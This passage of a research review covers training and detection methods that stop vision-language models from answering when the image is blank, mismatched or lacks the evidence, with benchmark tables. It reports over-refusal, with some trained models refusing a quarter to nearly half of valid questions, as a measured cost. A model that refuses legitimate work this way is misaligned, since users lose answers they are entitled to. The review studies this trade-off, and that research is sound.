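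The increase may partly reflect the judge's rule of counting garbled output as a mirage. On the development questions, the judge's estimate of the mirage rate rose from 44.8% to 69.7%, while the human estimate went from 39.4% to 34.8%, with wide margins of error. So it is unclear whether the first stage made mirages more common, but neither measurement suggests it removed most of them.

Training on the contrast from the theorem did not help much either. When Ahmed and colleagues tried it in the preliminary study, again changing only the projector, the mirage rate fell from 75.9% to 71.8%, as scored by the judge that reads only the response. They attribute the small drop to the fact that the no-image term cancels out, which leaves the model's answers to blank images untrained.

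The first stage did change what the model represents internally. Ahmed and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell valid images from unusable ones using activations from a late layer of the language model. The classifiers' score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.83 in the original model to 0.91 after the first stage, and was about the same, 0.89, after abstention training alone. Yet the mirage rate was 75.9% after the first stage and 6.1% after abstention training alone. Both trained models carried the information needed to recognise most unusable images, but only the one trained with abstention targets had learned to use it to decline.

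## Whether the effect reaches false details in a matching image

Training on mismatched images makes models decline to answer when the image belongs to another question, but there is little evidence that it makes them check the details of an image that fits. Models get better at noticing false details when their training examples contain them.

### False details in LRV-Instruction

LRV-Instruction, a training set from 2023, keeps the right image and puts the error into the instruction. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* describes how GPT-4 wrote its 400,000 instructions and answers without seeing the images, working from captions and lists of the objects in each photograph. Besides ordinary "positive" instructions, GPT-4 wrote three kinds of negative ones:

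- Instructions about something absent, such as a knife when the photograph shows only bread on a plate.
- Instructions that give a real object a wrong attribute, such as calling a white plate blue.
- Instructions that contain a factual error, such as a wrong name or event for a news photograph.

The target answer points out the mistake. Ten annotators checked a sample of 500 examples and found 85% of the answers acceptable, so about one in seven may have taught the model something wrong.

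Training on this data improved two small models of that time. On MME, a general benchmark, mPLUG-Owl-7B's accuracy rose from 55% to 78% on negative questions and from 62% to 69% on positive ones. MiniGPT4-7B's accuracy rose from 54% to 68% on negative questions and from 53% to 58% on positive ones. The gains on positive questions probably came from the new data's wider range of tasks.

The POPE benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a photograph. The table shows how far the improvement extended to this task, with mPLUG-Owl-7B's accuracy for each of POPE's three ways of choosing absent objects. Guessing would give 50%.

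| Absent objects in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 52% | 86% |
| Common in photographs generally | 57% | 73% |
| Often found with the objects in the image | 60% | 65% |

The gain shrank from 34 points to 5 as the absent objects became more plausible. Models tend to invent objects like those in the most plausible group, such as a knife next to bread.

Wrong attributes were harder than absent objects. GPT-4 scored the accuracy of responses to a held-out part of LRV-Instruction from 0 to 10. After training, mPLUG-Owl-7B scored 8.90 for absent objects, 6.50 for wrong attributes and 6.25 for factual errors, up from 4.20, 2.46 and 2.57. These scores probably overstate the benefit of training, because the test and training examples came from the same process.

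Accuracy also depended on the ratio of positive to negative training instructions. A model trained only on negative instructions answered 10% of positive questions correctly, because it had learned to say "no" to nearly everything. With two positive instructions for each negative one, it got 95% of positive questions right but fewer than 60% of negative questions. With equal numbers, it got 92% of positive questions and more than 80% of negative questions right, which the paper describes as the best compromise.

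### How a false premise differs from a swapped image

When a question contains a false premise, most of the image still matches the question. The table shows what a model has to check in each case.

| Question | Image | What reveals the problem | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the knife made of? | Chest X-ray | The topic of the image | Decline |
| What is the knife made of? | Bread on a white plate | A search of the table | "There is no knife" |
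| What is on the blue plate? | Bread on a white plate | The colour of the plate | "The plate is white, and it holds bread" |
| What is under the plate to the left of the cup? | A plate to the right of a cup | The positions of two objects | "The plate is to the right of the cup" |

The two cases also call for different responses. The model should decline to answer a question about the knife when the image is an X-ray, because it has nothing useful to report. But "none of the choices" would be a poor answer to the question about the blue plate, because the photograph of bread shows what the user probably wanted to know. Training on false premises therefore teaches the model to correct the user, which requires reading the true detail as well as rejecting the false one.

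Questions with false premises also have to be newly written, and their wording can give the answer away, as it can in edited captions. Swapping images avoids this problem by reusing existing questions. A dataset builder can reduce the risk by writing a true and a false version of each question for the same image.

### Negative questions alone and in pairs

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs*, compared negative questions used alone with negative questions used in pairs. They first built a test of 893 pairs of four-option questions. Each pair asks about the same image, once straightforwardly and once in a misleading way. For a photograph of two people in a kitchen, the misleading version might ask whether there are three. GPT-4o answered both versions correctly in 65.1% of pairs. When it got the straightforward version right, it failed the misleading one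 19.5% of the time. Many of its errors therefore came from the phrasing and not from an inability to see the relevant detail.

They then trained a small model on questions written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. There were two sets of 24,000 pairs. One used yes/no questions and short answers, and the other gave four options that combined right and wrong answers with right and wrong reasons. The table shows the model's average F1 score on POPE and how often it answered both versions correctly on a smaller test of 300 pairs. Guessing would get both versions right about 6% of the time.

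| Training questions | Both versions correct | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no set, positive only | 30.3% | 74.9 |
| Yes/no set, negative only | 0.0% | – |
| Yes/no set, both | 27.7% | 75.8 |
| Four-option set, positive only | 27.3% | 70.2 |
| Four-option set, negative only | 26.0% | 54.5 |
| Four-option set, both | 43.3% | 79.6 |

In the four-option set, training on both kinds of question worked much better than training on either alone. The combined run had twice as many examples, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement. Increasing the set from 48,000 questions to 112,000 raised the score by only another 2.3 points, and the yes/no pairs did not help even though there were just as many of them.

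The yes/no set may have failed partly because some of its answers are wrong. In a published example, the positive and negative versions both ask what a man is wearing in the same image, but the positive version gives "a plaid shirt" and the negative version gives "a green hoodie." A model can't match both answers, however accurately it perceives the image. The four-option set also has errors, but its format resembles the test's, which probably accounts for some of its advantage.

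Strict pairing may not be necessary. In another run, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4V for negative questions only, but about one in fourteen came out positive. A model trained on this mostly negative set answered 42.3% of test pairs correctly, almost as many as a model trained on the balanced four-option set. But its POPE score was eight points lower, so balance still seems to matter for simple questions about whether an object is present.

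The same small model, trained on 340,000 examples from LRV-Instruction, answered 30.0% of test pairs correctly. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to LRV-Instruction's unpaired negatives and lack of fine detail, although the question format also differs in this comparison.

These gains shrink when the model also receives a lot of ordinary training data. Liu and colleagues replaced part of a training mix of about 650,000 examples with their full set, then trained vision-language models built on three different language models. The share of pairs answered correctly rose by 1.7, 3.7 and 3.0 points. On 300 pairs, that is 5 to 11 more pairs correct, too few to rule out chance in any one model. POPE scores changed by between −1.4 and +1.0 points.

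### TIDE on HallusionBench

None of these experiments used swapped images. The most direct evidence on whether training with swapped images helps with details comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who tested their TIDE models on HallusionBench. This benchmark uses paired questions to test whether a model's answers depend on the image it is given. The main recipe scored 56.7%, about the same as the untrained model's 56.2%, and no other trained version beat the untrained model.

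The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.0 to +4.3 points, which rules out a large improvement but not a modest one. False abstentions could also hide a small gain in checking details, since declining a question about a valid image counts as a wrong answer.

The same recipe did sharply reduce mirages on MMStar, so its effect carries over to new questions when the image is blank or wrong. Miyai and colleagues' cross-training also suggests that the benefit is limited to such images, since training on mismatched images did not help a model notice that the correct option was missing.

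### One false detail among true ones

*FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice a single false detail in an otherwise true description. It first used yes/no questions at seven levels of detail, where the correct answer was always "no." The simplest questions named one absent object, and the longer ones added attributes and relations, all true except one. InternVL3.5-14B, an open model, correctly answered about 80% of the simplest questions on one set of images but only about 20% of the most detailed. On a second set, its accuracy fell from about 58% to 15%.

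This may be another case where a partly matching image makes a statement more probable, as a photograph of a grey cat would for "a white cat." In a long description, nearly every phrase matches the image and supports "yes," and only one counts against it.

A model could get a perfect score on those seven levels by always answering "no," so the main test uses pairs of questions. For a photograph of a cat and a door frame, one question is "Can you see cat and door frame?" and the other has "pillar" in place of "door frame." Each question has one "yes" option and four "no" options, each with a claim about what the image shows instead. The correct answer to the pillar question is "No, but I can see cat and door frame."

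Three settings cover objects, attributes and relations. In a fourth, a "what" question includes the false detail as if it were true. If a dog with brown fur is standing under a table, the question might be "What is the dog with yellow fur standing under?" Choosing "A table" counts as wrong because it means accepting that the fur is yellow. The correct option gives the dog's real colour.

The score is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly. Random choice gives 1/5 × 1/5 = 4%. In the first three settings, a model that first guesses between "yes" and "no" gets 1/2 × 1/8 = 6.25%.

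The table gives paired accuracy on FINER-CompreCap, which uses 560 images with human-written annotations. FINER-Tuning is the paper's training method.

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRV-Instruction model, 13B | 6.1% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.2% | 62.5% | 30.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with FINER-Tuning | 71.4% | 67.0% | 38.3% | 34.8% |
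| InternVL3.5-14B | 74.5% | 68.1% | 47.0% | 21.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B with FINER-Tuning | 80.0% | 78.9% | 71.2% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.7% | 77.3% | 77.8% | 58.2% |
| People (20 questions per setting) | 92.5% | 92.5% | 97.5% | 95.0% |

The model trained on LRV-Instruction did no better than guessing, even though its training covered false details. But it is much older and weaker than the other models, and there is no score for the same model before that training, so the comparison cannot show whether LRV-Instruction helped.

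"What" questions were the hardest for most models. InternVL3.5-14B detected false attributes fairly well when asked about them directly but usually did not flag them when the question was about something else. Ordinary users are more likely to include a false detail in a question about something else, because people seldom ask a model to check their assumptions.

Some of the "false" details may be true. Language models wrote them, and a larger vision-language model checked them against the images. Human scores suggest that most questions are sound, but people checked only small samples.

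### Training on fine-grained false premises

FINER-Tuning builds its training data from detailed image captions in three steps:

1. A language model extracts a true phrase from the caption, such as "a car with a chrome bumper."
2. It changes one element to make a false phrase, such as "a car with a yellow bumper."
3. Templates or the language model turn the two phrases into two questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

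For the question about the yellow bumper, the preferred answer is "no" with the correct description, and the rejected answer is "yes." For the question about the chrome bumper, "yes" is preferred. Xiao and colleagues train on these with DPO, using between 40,000 and 160,000 examples per model. The loss is

−log σ( β (Δ − Δ_ref) ),

where Δ is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, Δ_ref is the same difference under a frozen copy of the original model, and β is 0.1. Because each image has a true and a false question, a model that always favours "no" gains on one and loses on the other.

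A model might still lower the loss without using the image by favouring the more ordinary phrase, since chrome bumpers are more common than yellow ones. This is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the trained models also did better on tests that other groups wrote. On HallusionBench, the four models gained between 1.7 and 3.3 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Ahmed and colleagues used for most of their follow-up tests, gained 3.1.

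That gain falls within TIDE's interval, so the two HallusionBench results do not show that false premises work better than swapped images. The training also differed in size and method, since FINER-Tuning trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 120,000 preference examples, while TIDE's abstention stage used ordinary fine-tuning on 3,200 draws.

HaloQuest, a benchmark with free-form answers, gives a clearer picture of what the models learned. It scores three kinds of question separately.

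| Model | False premise | Too little information | Visually difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.9 → 73.9 | 38.0 → 57.0 | 50.5 → 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.2 → 87.5 | 76.0 → 86.7 | 66.5 → 65.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.4 → 80.7 | 51.2 → 66.9 | 66.5 → 65.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 70.0 → 79.2 | 54.5 → 61.2 | 63.7 → 63.7 |

All four models became better at rejecting false premises and at recognising when an image does not contain enough information, but none improved on the visually difficult questions. FINER-Tuning seems to have trained them to check a question against details they could already detect, without improving their visual perception.

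Ordinary descriptions improved only slightly. On AMBER, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of invented objects fell from 5.3% to 5.0% and InternVL3.5-14B's from 7.9% to 7.4%. Both models mentioned about as many real objects as before, so the drop did not come from writing less. A request for a description contains no false premise to reject, which may be why the training had little effect.

### Transfer between kinds of false detail

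Xiao and colleagues also trained InternVL3.5-8B on one kind of false detail at a time, keeping the total at 160,000 examples. The table shows paired accuracy on FINER-CompreCap.

| Trained on | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 74.2% | 71.9% | 49.8% | 25.5% |
| Objects | 78.8% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 28.7% |
| Attributes | 71.3% | 76.7% | 56.8% | 26.5% |
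| Relations | 69.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% | 24.1% |
| "What" questions | 75.9% | 75.3% | 55.0% | 46.5% |
| All four | 76.5% | 78.3% | 64.1% | 36.1% |

Training only on absent objects raised accuracy on attributes and relations by more than four points each. Training on relations raised accuracy on relations by almost 17 points but lowered accuracy on objects by five. Accuracy on "what" questions improved by 21 points only when the model trained on them. The models evidently learned something general about rejecting false statements, but most of the benefit for relations and "what" questions came from examples of the same kind.

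The training method also affects the result. When Xiao and colleagues used the same true and false questions for supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the preferred answer without comparing it with a rejected one, paired accuracy on objects fell from 74.2% to 37.5%. With DPO, it rose to 76.5%. The supervised runs used a learning rate twenty times higher, so the difference may not be due to the training method alone. Still, adding fine-grained false premises to TIDE could reduce accuracy, because TIDE relies on supervised fine-tuning.

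DPO also worked better with both versions of each question than with the false ones alone. Paired accuracy on relations was 64.1% with both and 52.4% with only the false ones. This agrees with the results from LRV-Instruction and Liu and colleagues, though the three studies used different models and data.

### Missing evidence in a matching video

An image can also match the question and contain no false detail, yet leave out the one thing needed to answer. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested this with 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes. In the answerable version, a video shows the outcome. In some of the unanswerable versions, a wall hides the outcome, or the video of a chaotic process such as tumbling dice stops too early to predict it. In the others, the video stays the same but the question has no answer, for instance because no ball in the video has the colour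 it mentions.

A topic check does not help with the hidden and shortened videos, because they show the right scene. The score is a model's accuracy on answerable videos multiplied by the difference between its abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable items. A model that always or never abstains scores zero, and a perfect score is 1.

None of the 16 models did well without a prompt that mentioned abstaining. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.292, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.199 and GPT-5 Pro scored 0.126. Models typically detected impossible questions about four times as often as missing visual evidence. In the chaotic scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 54.6% of the impossible questions but only 6.5% of those about videos that ended too soon.

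This gap is a reason to interpret tests of false premises carefully. If a question's wording reveals that something is wrong, a model can decline to answer without checking the image. A model may therefore do well on such questions and still answer confidently when the video doesn't show the outcome.

Pramono and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of three open models to distinguish answerable from unanswerable items, then tested them on a different kind of unanswerable item. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the classifiers scored between 0.57 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. These scores are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best-performing layer.

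They then computed the average difference between the model's activations for unanswerable and answerable videos, using one kind of item, and added it to the activations while the model answered questions about another kind. The prompt allowed the model to reply "I don't know."

Differences computed from hidden outcomes, or from impossible questions about the same scenes, raised abstention on answerable videos from 11% to 75%. Differences from the chaotic scenes raised it only to 15%. So Qwen3-VL-8B represents several, but not all, kinds of missing evidence in a similar way.

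### A topic check or a general habit

These results could mean that a model trained on swapped images learns to check little more than the topic, because that is enough to lower the training loss. They could also mean that it learns to compare the question with the image more generally, but needs examples of finer mismatches before it does this for details such as a knife or the colour of a plate.

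The HallusionBench result and Miyai and colleagues' cross-training favour the first account, since a general habit should have produced some improvement on details. Transfer also seems poor in the other direction, since the model that Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned on LRV-Instruction produced mirages for blank and wrong images more often than the model without this fine-tuning.

FINER-Tuning supports the second account. Training on absent objects helped with attributes and relations, and training on false details helped models recognise when an image contained too little information. The shared internal signal in Qwen3-VL-8B could let such a habit spread. In TIDE's tests, models trained on swapped images also declined most wrong images from the right domain, so they were checking more than the topic.

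But all the successful transfers to false details started from training examples with a matching image and an error in the question, not from swapped images. The first account is therefore better supported for TIDE as it stands, although a gain of three or four points on details remains possible.

An experiment that none of these papers ran could separate the two. It would train the same model on four sets of equal size:

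- Ordinary examples only.
- Ordinary examples and swapped images.
- Ordinary examples and fine-grained false premises.
- Ordinary examples, swapped images and false premises.

All four runs would use the same loss and several random seeds, and each trained model would be tested on mismatched images, questions whose correct answer is not listed, and question pairs that test for false details. HallusionBench is too imprecise for this comparison, but FINER-DOCCI, the larger of Xiao and colleagues' two test sets, has about 35,000 question pairs and could be used to detect much smaller changes. HumbleBench could cover missing answers because it includes "None of the above" among its five options. Its questions with a correct listed option would need a separate score, to check whether the model had simply learned to choose "None of the above" more often.

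The number of false premises in the training data should also vary, say from 1,000 to 100,000. If swapped images teach a general habit, a model already trained on them should need fewer false premises to reach the same accuracy on details than a model trained without them. If they teach only a topic check, both models should need the same number.

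## The cost in refused valid questions, compared with prompts and detectors

A model trained on mismatched pairs declines to answer when the image seems to fit the question poorly. Some valid images also fit poorly, so the method's main drawback is false abstention, where the model refuses a question it should answer. The share of mismatched pairs in the training data affects how often this happens, and developers can partly correct the problem after training.

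### The training share as a prior

Suppose a question about an X-ray comes with an X-ray that fits it only loosely, and a fit this loose is twice as common among mismatched pairs as among matched ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this pair is mismatched are twice the odds of a mismatch in the data as a whole, so they still depend on how common mismatches are.

| Share of mismatched pairs | Odds in the data | Odds for this pair | Chance of a mismatch |
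|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, in training | 1 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| 75%, in training | 3 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 1%, in deployment | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 2% |

Training loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data, so the model tends to learn how often mismatches occur in training. A model that is otherwise sure of the answer would answer this question after training on 20% mismatches but decline it after training on 75%. If only 1% of the images users upload are mismatched, 98% of refusals in such cases would be mistakes.

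The share of mismatched images in training matters only when the evidence is ambiguous. A black rectangle never appears in a matched pair, so a model should decline to answer questions about one at any share.

TIDE, with its 75% share, is less biased towards declining than the table suggests, because Ahmed and colleagues average the loss over the tokens of each target. The first token decides whether the model declines, but it contributes only 1/16 or 1/23 of the loss on an abstention, compared with about a third on a typical three-token answer. With these weights, the 75% share acts like a share of roughly 31%, and the chance of a mismatch in the example falls from 86% to about 47%. This calculation uses the published settings but is not in the paper.

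### How often trained models refuse valid questions

Miyai and colleagues found a trade-off between abstention and ordinary accuracy when they raised the share of unsolvable questions from 0% to 30%, 40% and 67%. The base-rate argument would explain this trade-off.

TIDE raised false abstention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across four training runs that differed only in the random seed. The runs with the fewest mirages refused the most valid questions. InternVL3-8B varied even more. Its second run had a mirage rate of 2.9% instead of 13.5%, but false abstention was 44.3% instead of 6.2%, and accuracy on valid questions was 35.9% instead of 49.6%.

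The runs on different subsets of TIDE's data show when the share matters. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 500 development questions, each paired with its correct image.

| Training examples | Abstention share | False abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid only | 0% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Valid and blank | 50% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Valid and out-of-domain wrong | 50% | 2.8% | 58.2% |
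| Valid and in-domain wrong | 50% | 10.8% | 53.8% |
| Valid and both wrong kinds | 67% | 26.4% | 47.2% |
| All four versions | 75% | 22.2% | 51.8% |
| Valid, blank and random wrong images | 75% | 24.0% | 48.4% |
| Valid, with generic refusals | 75% | 0.4% | 56.8% |

With a 50% share, false abstention was zero for blank images but 10.8% for in-domain wrong images, which resemble the right ones. Generic refusals, where it is clear from the question alone that no photograph could answer it, caused almost no false abstention even at 75%.

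The run with random wrong images refused 24.0% of valid questions, though it should have refused few if the model judged each kind of image separately. Only about one in ten of its wrong images came from the question's own domain, so valid images far outnumbered wrong images of the same kind. A large overall share of abstentions in training therefore seems to make a model more cautious in general. However, each row is a single run, and the choice of seed alone can change false abstention by 20 points.

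False abstention lowers accuracy by less than the share of questions refused, because the model would have got some of those questions wrong anyway. The model trained on all four versions answered 51.8% of questions correctly. If it had given the valid-only model's answers and refused 22.2% of the questions at random, it would have answered 43.7% correctly. In the second InternVL3-8B run, the refusal rate on valid questions rose by 38 percentage points, but the share answered correctly fell by only about 14 points.

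### Correcting the odds with a token bias

A developer can change the odds of abstention without retraining. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Adding a constant b to the logit of the token that begins an abstention multiplies the odds of declining by e^b. To correct for a training share of 75% and a deployment share of 1%, the odds must fall from 3 to 1/99, so

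b = ln( (1/99) / 3 ) = −5.7.

In the example, this changes the odds of a mismatch from 6:1 to the correct 2:99. The correction assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate and that mismatches in deployment resemble those in training. It also treats a mirage and a refusal as equally harmful. If a mirage did more than about 50 times as much harm as a refusal, as it might in a hospital, declining would still be better.

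When Ahmed and colleagues applied a bias of this kind to one of their Qwen2.5-VL-7B runs, false abstention on the development questions fell from 29.2% to 10.0%, while the mirage rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. Two runs with different seeds had mirage rates 8.1 points apart without a bias, but at most 2.7 points apart once biases were set to equalize their false abstention. The two runs distinguished right images from wrong ones about equally well, but one declined more readily.

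The value of this trade depends on how common mismatches are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests have an unusable image, with blank, in-domain and out-of-domain images equally common. At the rates measured on the development questions, the three versions of the model would produce these errors:

| Model | Mirages | Valid questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45 | 158 |
| Trained | 6 | 2,891 |
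| Trained, with the bias | 10 | 990 |

The bias prevents about 1,900 refusals and allows four more mirages. Even with the bias, the training adds about 24 refusals for each mirage it prevents. If 20% of the images were unusable, it would add about one refusal for each mirage prevented.

### Prompts

A prompt can also encourage a model to decline, either through an added "none" option or through an instruction. Miyai and colleagues tried both on models available in early 2024. The table gives dual accuracy when the correct answer is not among the choices.

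| Model | Unchanged prompt | "None of the above" option | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| CogVLM-17B | 0.5% | 39.3% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 18.3% | 18.2% | 38.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4V | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% |

LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM almost never declined to answer on their own, so adding a "None of the above" option gave them a way to decline in a familiar format. LLaVA-NeXT-34B already declined many questions in its own words. The added option came with an instruction to answer with a letter, which discouraged such replies. The model also rarely chose "None of the above," which may never have been a correct answer in its training data.

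Later tests suggest that the instruction to answer with a letter was part of the problem. In *CLIP-UP*, Vardi, Nir and Shamir (2025) found that InternVL3-8B declined 44.5% of unsolvable questions when it could answer freely, but none when it had to give a letter and had no "none" option. With that option added to the letter format, it declined 66.5%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 89%. Newer models therefore do use a "none" option, but they still miss many unsolvable questions.

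Prompting would work less well in practice than in these tests. The option added for mismatched images states that the image and question are irrelevant to each other, but a developer usually won't know in advance which problem to describe in the prompt.

With open-ended questions, the same instruction can affect models very differently. Vardi and colleagues told several models to reply "I cannot answer" when they lacked information. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, correct abstention rose only from 11.1% to 14.5%. In Ovis2-16B, it rose from 12.2% to 94.4%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 69.6% to 29.4%.

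Ahmed and colleagues compared prompts with training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An instruction to abstain gave a mirage rate of 7.0% and a false abstention rate of 38.0%. The trained model had lower rates, 6.0% and 29.2%, even without the token bias. Asking the untrained model to judge first whether the image supported the question cut the mirage rate to 0.8%, but the model then refused 71.4% of valid questions.

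### Detectors and gates

A detector scores how well an image fits a question, and a gate withholds the model's answer if the score is too low. Ahmed and colleagues tested eight published detectors. One of the best uses SigLIP, a model that, like CLIP, measures how well an image and a text match. Another is a hidden-state probe, a small classifier that takes the vision-language model's internal activations as input. The table compares both detectors with training, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

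| Method | Mirage rate | False abstention | Valid questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| SigLIP gate | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Hidden-state probe | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |
| TIDE | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |

The gates matched TIDE on mirages but kept fewer correct answers. A gate can only discard answers, so it can't increase the number of correct ones. Training can teach the model to decline and also improve the answers it still gives. Training on valid examples alone also raised accuracy, so part of TIDE's advantage may come from practice at answering this kind of question.

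A gate also lets through any mirage the model produces on an input the gate accepts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers fewer than half of unusable inputs as if they supported the question, so many of the inputs the gate wrongly accepts don't lead to a mirage. Idefics3-8B does this with 88% of them, so most of the gate's mistakes would let a mirage through. This is probably why training did better across models. At equal false abstention, TIDE had the lower mirage rate in nine of 13 comparable training runs and the SigLIP gate in one. The other three showed no clear difference.

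Ahmed and colleagues also built a gate from the similarity scores of TIDE's first training stage, which adjusts only the projector. This gate rejected about 6% of valid images on both models, but the false abstention rates based on the judge's ratings were 54.6% for Pixtral-12B and 81.9% for Aya-Vision-8B. Those rates also include responses that passed the gate but did not answer the question. Changing the projector had probably damaged the models' answers, so the gate's rejection rate understated the harm to users.

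TC-LIA, the detector that Miah and colleagues developed, uses a CLIP image encoder but examines more than its final output. The encoder divides the image into patches and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, TC-LIA finds the ten patches most similar to the question and averages their similarity. It then combines four measurements into one score:

- The final similarity between the whole image and the question (50%).
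- The average patch similarity in the later half of the layers (25%).
- The increase from the earlier half to the later half (15%).
- The slope across all the layers (10%).

The idea is that similarity should rise in the later layers if some part of the image is relevant to the question. TC-LIA requires no training, and the developer can run it before the vision-language model, which avoids generating an answer that the gate would reject.

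The full system adds a check for blank images, an estimate of the image's domain and the vision-language model's own judgement. For that judgement, the model is prompted to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank when it answers. A small classifier trained on labelled examples combines these signals.

Miah and colleagues report classification accuracy but not false abstentions. Their figures still set an upper limit on these, because every error either accepts an unusable image, rejects a valid one, or confuses an unrelated image with a blank one. Subtracting the accepted unusable images from the total errors gives the most false abstentions there could have been. The table gives these limits, calculated using the fact that a quarter of the inputs were valid.

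| Method | Unusable images accepted | Valid images rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4's own classification | 23.6% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8's own classification | 15.3% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B's own classification | 13.2% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B's own classification | 9.6% | 31% |
| TC-LIA alone | 10.0% | 36% |
| Full system with Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 22% |

The stronger models rejected very few valid images when asked to classify them. Adding the other detectors to Claude Opus 4.8 roughly halved the unusable images it accepted but may have raised false rejections from 3% to 22%. The prompt alone may therefore be the better choice for such a model when mismatches are rare. Every unusable image a model accepted counts as a failure in these figures, even if the model would then have described it accurately, so they can't be compared with TIDE's results at equal false abstention.

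Detectors also struggle with in-domain images. One measure of a detector is the chance that it scores a valid pair higher than a mismatched one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. SigLIP scored 0.94 on out-of-domain images but only 0.79 on in-domain ones. TC-LIA scored 0.50 on wrong images from ReXVQA, a set of chest X-ray questions.

The best hidden-state probe scored 0.90 overall, but only 0.81 when it read a layer chosen without tuning. A probe also requires access to the model's activations, which companies do not provide for commercial models. Developers must also train a new probe for each model.

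A probe's training labels matter too. Ben-Levi and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether a model would give the same answer without the image, not whether the image was the right one for the question. When Ahmed and colleagues used these probes as a gate, the mirage rate was 13.1%, compared with 6.4% for abstention training alone, according to a judge that read only the response. The gated model also answered fewer valid questions correctly, 39.4% compared with 50.6%. Ben-Levi and colleagues report that the probes are more accurate when they compare two matched examples, one mirage-like and one not, but a deployed system has no such pair for a new question.

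### CLIP-UP's small trained add-on

A score can also be an input to the model instead of a filter on its output. CLIP-UP, by Vardi and colleagues, combines the question with each answer option and turns each combination into a vector using a version of CLIP. It then multiplies each vector element by element with the image's vector. A single trained layer converts the results into one extra input for the language model, whose weights do not change. For questions without options, CLIP-UP compares the image with the question alone.

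The multiple-choice training data contain 699 answerable questions, each paired with an unanswerable version, so half the examples have the target "I cannot answer." Training LLaVA-1.5-7B took about 23 minutes on two consumer graphics cards. A second version adds LoRA adapters that also receive the CLIP vectors. The table shows average results across the three kinds of unsolvable question in Miyai and colleagues' benchmark.

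| Model | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Correct abstention | Dual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Instruction | 65.9% | 43.6% | 31.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LoRA fine-tuning | 62.6% | 76.7% | 50.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP-UP | 59.7% | 80.3% | 51.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP-UP with LoRA | 60.7% | 83.3% | 53.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | Instruction | 86.4% | 80.2% | 70.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | LoRA fine-tuning | 86.3% | 82.1% | 71.6% |
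| InternVL3-8B | CLIP-UP | 84.1% | 91.0% | 77.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | CLIP-UP with LoRA | 85.8% | 90.9% | 79.2% |

On the newer InternVL3-8B, fine-tuning barely beat the instruction, although the instruction had the advantage of naming the problem. CLIP-UP with LoRA abstained correctly nine percentage points more often than fine-tuning alone, with almost the same ordinary accuracy. This comes close to comparing the two methods at equal rates of false abstention, but ordinary accuracy doesn't measure that rate because it counts refusals and wrong answers together.

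CLIP-UP keeps much of its effect without CLIP. When Vardi and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a learned input that was the same for every question and contained no information about the image, dual accuracy was 45.3%, compared with 51.2% for the full method and 4.9% for a plain prompt. The learned input probably acts like a good instruction, getting the model to use information it already had.

A classifier trained on the CLIP vectors and used as a gate accepted only 46% of ordinary questions across all orderings of the options, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's dual accuracy with this gate was 25.3%. The vectors were therefore much more useful as an input that the model could combine with its own processing of the image.

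CLIP-UP can also reduce false abstention without retraining, by mixing random noise into the extra input to weaken that input's effect. With 30% noise, LLaVA-1.5-7B's ordinary accuracy rose by 2.6 points and its dual accuracy fell by 3.8. With 50% or more, the method stopped working.

### Steering internal features

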